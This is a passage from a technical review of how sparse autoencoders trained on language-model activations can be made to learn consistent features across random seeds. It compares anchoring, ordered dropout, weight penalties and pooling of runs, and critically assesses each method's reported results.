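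$$(1,0) = 0.71\,(0.71,\,0.71) + 0.71\,(0.71,\,-0.71).$$

The same is true if we rotate the four latents by any other angle. An L1 penalty or a limit of one active latent would single out the true dictionary here, but with $K = 2$ the learned dictionary depends on the random seed.

Training can also get stuck at a solution that isn't optimal. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 never occur together, and an SAE has one live latent that responds to both and one dead latent. Wherever the live latent points between the two features, the squared errors on them add up to 1. Changing this latent can't reduce the total while it responds to both features, and the dead latent receives no gradient. Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions, in which neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve on its own, are widespread.

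Their proofs use an approximation that treats features as if they appeared one at a time. It requires that inputs contain at most one feature on average, but inputs in the paper's synthetic benchmark average ten.

The remedy they propose is feature anchoring. They choose $k$ directions $v_i$ that they already know and penalise the first $k$ latents for departing from them:

$$\lambda_{\text{anchor}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( \lVert w_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lVert u_i - v_i \rVert^2 \right).$$

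In the example with four features, anchoring one latent to $(1,0)$ rules out all the rotated dictionaries.

The benchmark has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and SAEs with 16,000 latents. Tang and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if the similarity exceeded 0.95, and left the anchored features out of the count. Anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. L1 SAEs recovered no features with or without anchoring. Their average best similarity was only 0.21 to 0.25, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. L1 did so much better in other synthetic tests that poor tuning seems likely here.

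Tang and colleagues averaged the embeddings from the image model CLIP for each of 1,000 image classes and used each average as a stand-in for a true feature. With 30 anchors, the average best similarity for TopK rose from 0.52 to 0.85. This increase probably overstates the benefit, because CLIP embeddings share a large common component that the method doesn't subtract, so the averages of different classes are already similar. A latent anchored to one dog breed may therefore match the averages for several others without representing those breeds. Comparing the anchors directly with the other class averages would show how much this similarity contributes to the increase.

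Anchoring takes little computation, but it requires directions that researchers already know. Labelled examples can supply some, though researchers often use SAEs to find concepts they have no labels for. Anchored latents should agree between seeds by construction, so a test of whether the method improves stability has to use the other latents.

### Putting the latents in order

Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs often divide the same subspace differently from run to run. Ordering the latents can reduce this variation. In a linear autoencoder with two latents, any two independent directions in the plane of greatest variance reconstruct the data equally well. But if the first latent also has to reconstruct the data as well as possible on its own, it must point in the direction of greatest variance.

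Rippel, Gelbart and Adams developed this idea in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014). At each training step, their method picks a random cutoff and removes all hidden units after it, so the earlier units must manage without the later ones. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, apply it to TopK SAEs by minimising

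$$\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:\ell} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from those active latents that are among the first $\ell$ in the dictionary, and $p_\ell$ is the weight of that cutoff. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, uses only a few cutoffs, so the latents between two cutoffs remain interchangeable.

The usual measures of agreement match latents regardless of position, so any improvement in agreement has to come from better directions rather than from the order itself.

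Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time and some much more common than others. They trained each method with ten seeds:

| Method | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed cutoffs | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

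The large gain in similarity to the true features is the best evidence for the method. However, Wang and colleagues were surprised that a more restricted SAE also had the lowest error, so they ran a second test modelled on that of Song and colleagues, with 32 features in 16 dimensions. In this test, the ordered SAEs had a higher error than the others and were about as consistent between runs.

They also state a theorem that the ordered loss recovers the true dictionary exactly if the spark condition holds and the features are ordered by frequency. The theorem doesn't seem to hold in general. Suppose two features of strength 1 have directions 45 degrees apart, with one present on three quarters of inputs and the other on the rest. The SAE may use one latent per input. The true dictionary has a loss of 0.125 if the two cutoffs are weighted equally. Tilting the first latent 9 degrees towards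 the rarer feature and using it for every input lowers the loss to 0.105. The proof assumes that adjusting the last direction can always reduce the remaining error, which isn't true here. Ordering can therefore introduce an error, because early latents have to reconstruct inputs without the later ones.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, ordered SAEs put their latents in a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs did. Their early latents were also more similar between runs, but their average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower. They fell behind the Matryoshka version with random cutoffs somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and at around the first 128 on Pythia-70M. They also reconstructed slightly worse and took more computation to train.

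Gerasimov and colleagues had better results with HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $K$. On GPT-2, at 64 active latents, it reduced the share of unstable latents from 9.8% to 2.8% and raised the share of stable ones from 52% to 72%. Explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights:

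$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_w \left( \lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 \right).$$

Unlike the L1 penalty, this L2 penalty acts on weights instead of activations. Because the decoder directions are kept at length one, the decoder term is constant and only the encoder weights shrink.

They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, with $\lambda_w$ at 0 or 0.0001 and three seeds. With the penalty, the share of live latents shared by all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the average similarity of a live latent to its closest counterpart rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

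The penalty probably works by pruning latents. It shrinks encoder weights, while gradients from the reconstruction error keep them large for latents that often reach the top $K$. A latent that rarely reaches the top $K$ receives little of this gradient, so its weights shrink. Its pre-activations then get smaller, so it reaches the top $K$ even less often and eventually dies. At $K = 40$, only 1,699 latents survived, about a tenth of the dictionary.

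The rise from 2% to 35% therefore partly reflects a smaller denominator. The number of shared latents went from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn largely the same features, but they didn't test this.

They also tested steering at $K = 40$, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the language model's activations while it generates text. They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE, used three prompts for each latent with a valid description, and had GPT-5.1 judge whether the text moved towards the description. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 cases without the penalty (6.3%) and in 72 of 555 with it (13.0%). The second total is smaller because 115 of the 300 latents from the SAE with the penalty had no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 8.0%, a much smaller improvement.

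The live latents were about equally similar to one another with and without the penalty at this $K$, so less overlap between directions can't explain the gain. Jedryszek and Crook attribute it to removing redundant or little-used latents. This pruning makes the penalty light on compute but unsuitable for anyone who wants broad coverage of rare features.

*Aligned Training* deals with weak latents without removing them. It found that in all common SAE designs, the dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder directions is close to either 1 or 0, and that the latents near 0 are mostly uninterpretable. Its method fixes the product at 1 for every latent. If an activation is 3 times a latent's decoder direction, that latent's pre-activation is then also 3, apart from the biases. The paper reports better consistency between seeds and better reconstruction, and the method adds no parameter to tune.

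### Combining several runs

Researchers can train several SAEs and use what they have in common, instead of restricting a single SAE. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) use mutual feature regularisation, which trains SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. They reason that a feature is more likely to be real if several SAEs find it than if only one does. They report that the method helped SAEs learn the known features of synthetic data and reduced reconstruction loss on GPT-2 Small by up to 21%.

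Training at least two SAEs at once multiplies the compute required. Agreement within a group is also no longer independent evidence, because the SAEs are trained to agree. Measuring seed dependence would require training separate groups and comparing them with each other.

Another approach is to train several SAEs and combine them into an ensemble. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) does this with bagging, which combines models trained separately, and boosting, which trains each new model on the errors of the earlier ones. Bagging eight TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and $K = 64$, and keeping all their latents gives 131,072 latents, with up to 512 active per input. Many of these latents are near copies of each other.

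Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the copies by building a dictionary of the usual size:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Go through all their decoder directions and keep each one only if its similarity to every direction already kept is below 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each remaining direction recurs across the runs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that recur most often, and tune it on about 2 million tokens.

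After tuning, the pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the directions that recurred least did worse than one that started from random directions and trained for the same 2 million tokens. The pooled SAE also did about as well as a standard TopK SAE on other tests. Its descriptions scored higher (0.850 against 0.818) and its best single latents classified text slightly better, but it scored slightly lower at removing spurious correlations (0.258 against 0.269).

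The other methods that Gerasimov and colleagues tried for stabilizing latents on GPT-2 all reduced explained variance. For example, giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little could make latents more stable, but it made reconstruction much worse.

Each source SAE was trained on one billion tokens, so pooling ten of them takes ten times the usual SAE training, while the tuning adds almost nothing. The runs can share the language model's activations, which saves some computation. Despite the extra training, pooling may be a better use of computation than one long run, because longer training leaves most of the unstable latents in place, while pooling a modest number of runs removed most of them.

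However, tuning made some of the pooled directions less reproducible again. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. A stricter test of the method would be to build two dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and compare them after tuning.

### Agreement on the wrong directions

Perfect agreement between runs is easy to achieve without recovering any features. If every run kept the same random decoder directions and trained only the encoder, the dictionaries would be identical.

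When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs for Pythia-70M from the same seed on two different text collections, the dictionaries had a similarity of 0.8. They suspect that the later latents had hardly moved from their starting directions.

Training can also lead different seeds to the same errors. In the synthetic test of Wang and colleagues, the ordered SAEs had a similarity of 0.81 to the truth. If their errors were unrelated, two runs should have a similarity of about $0.81^2 = 0.66$ to each other, and they did. By the same calculation, two TopK runs should have had a similarity of only 0.23 to each other, but theirs was 0.57. Chance matches can't account for most of that difference, so the TopK runs must have shared many errors. A likely cause is that the most common feature was present on over 80% of inputs, so many latents could have picked up part of it in every run.

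A constraint can exclude the true direction. Suppose an archetypal SAE without the relaxation is trained on uncentred activations, with ordinary code at $(1,0)$, Python at $(1,1)$ and all other text at $(0,0)$. No weighted average of these points has the Python direction $(0,1)$, because Python never occurs without code. The closest possible direction is the diagonal, so every run could learn the same Python latent, 45 degrees from the true direction. Anchoring has a similar risk because an anchor that doesn't correspond to a feature would still appear in every run.

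Tests with known features can detect such errors. Wang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Marks and colleagues ran them on synthetic data and reported better recovery. Fel and colleagues used known objects and class directions, which are a weaker check because they may not be the features the network uses. Jedryszek and Crook didn't test the weight penalty against known features, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test pooled dictionaries that way. Pooling could well fail such a test. In the synthetic data with 20 features in one plane, the latents for those features rarely recurred, so choosing directions by recurrence would favour the other 80 features and could discard some of the 20.
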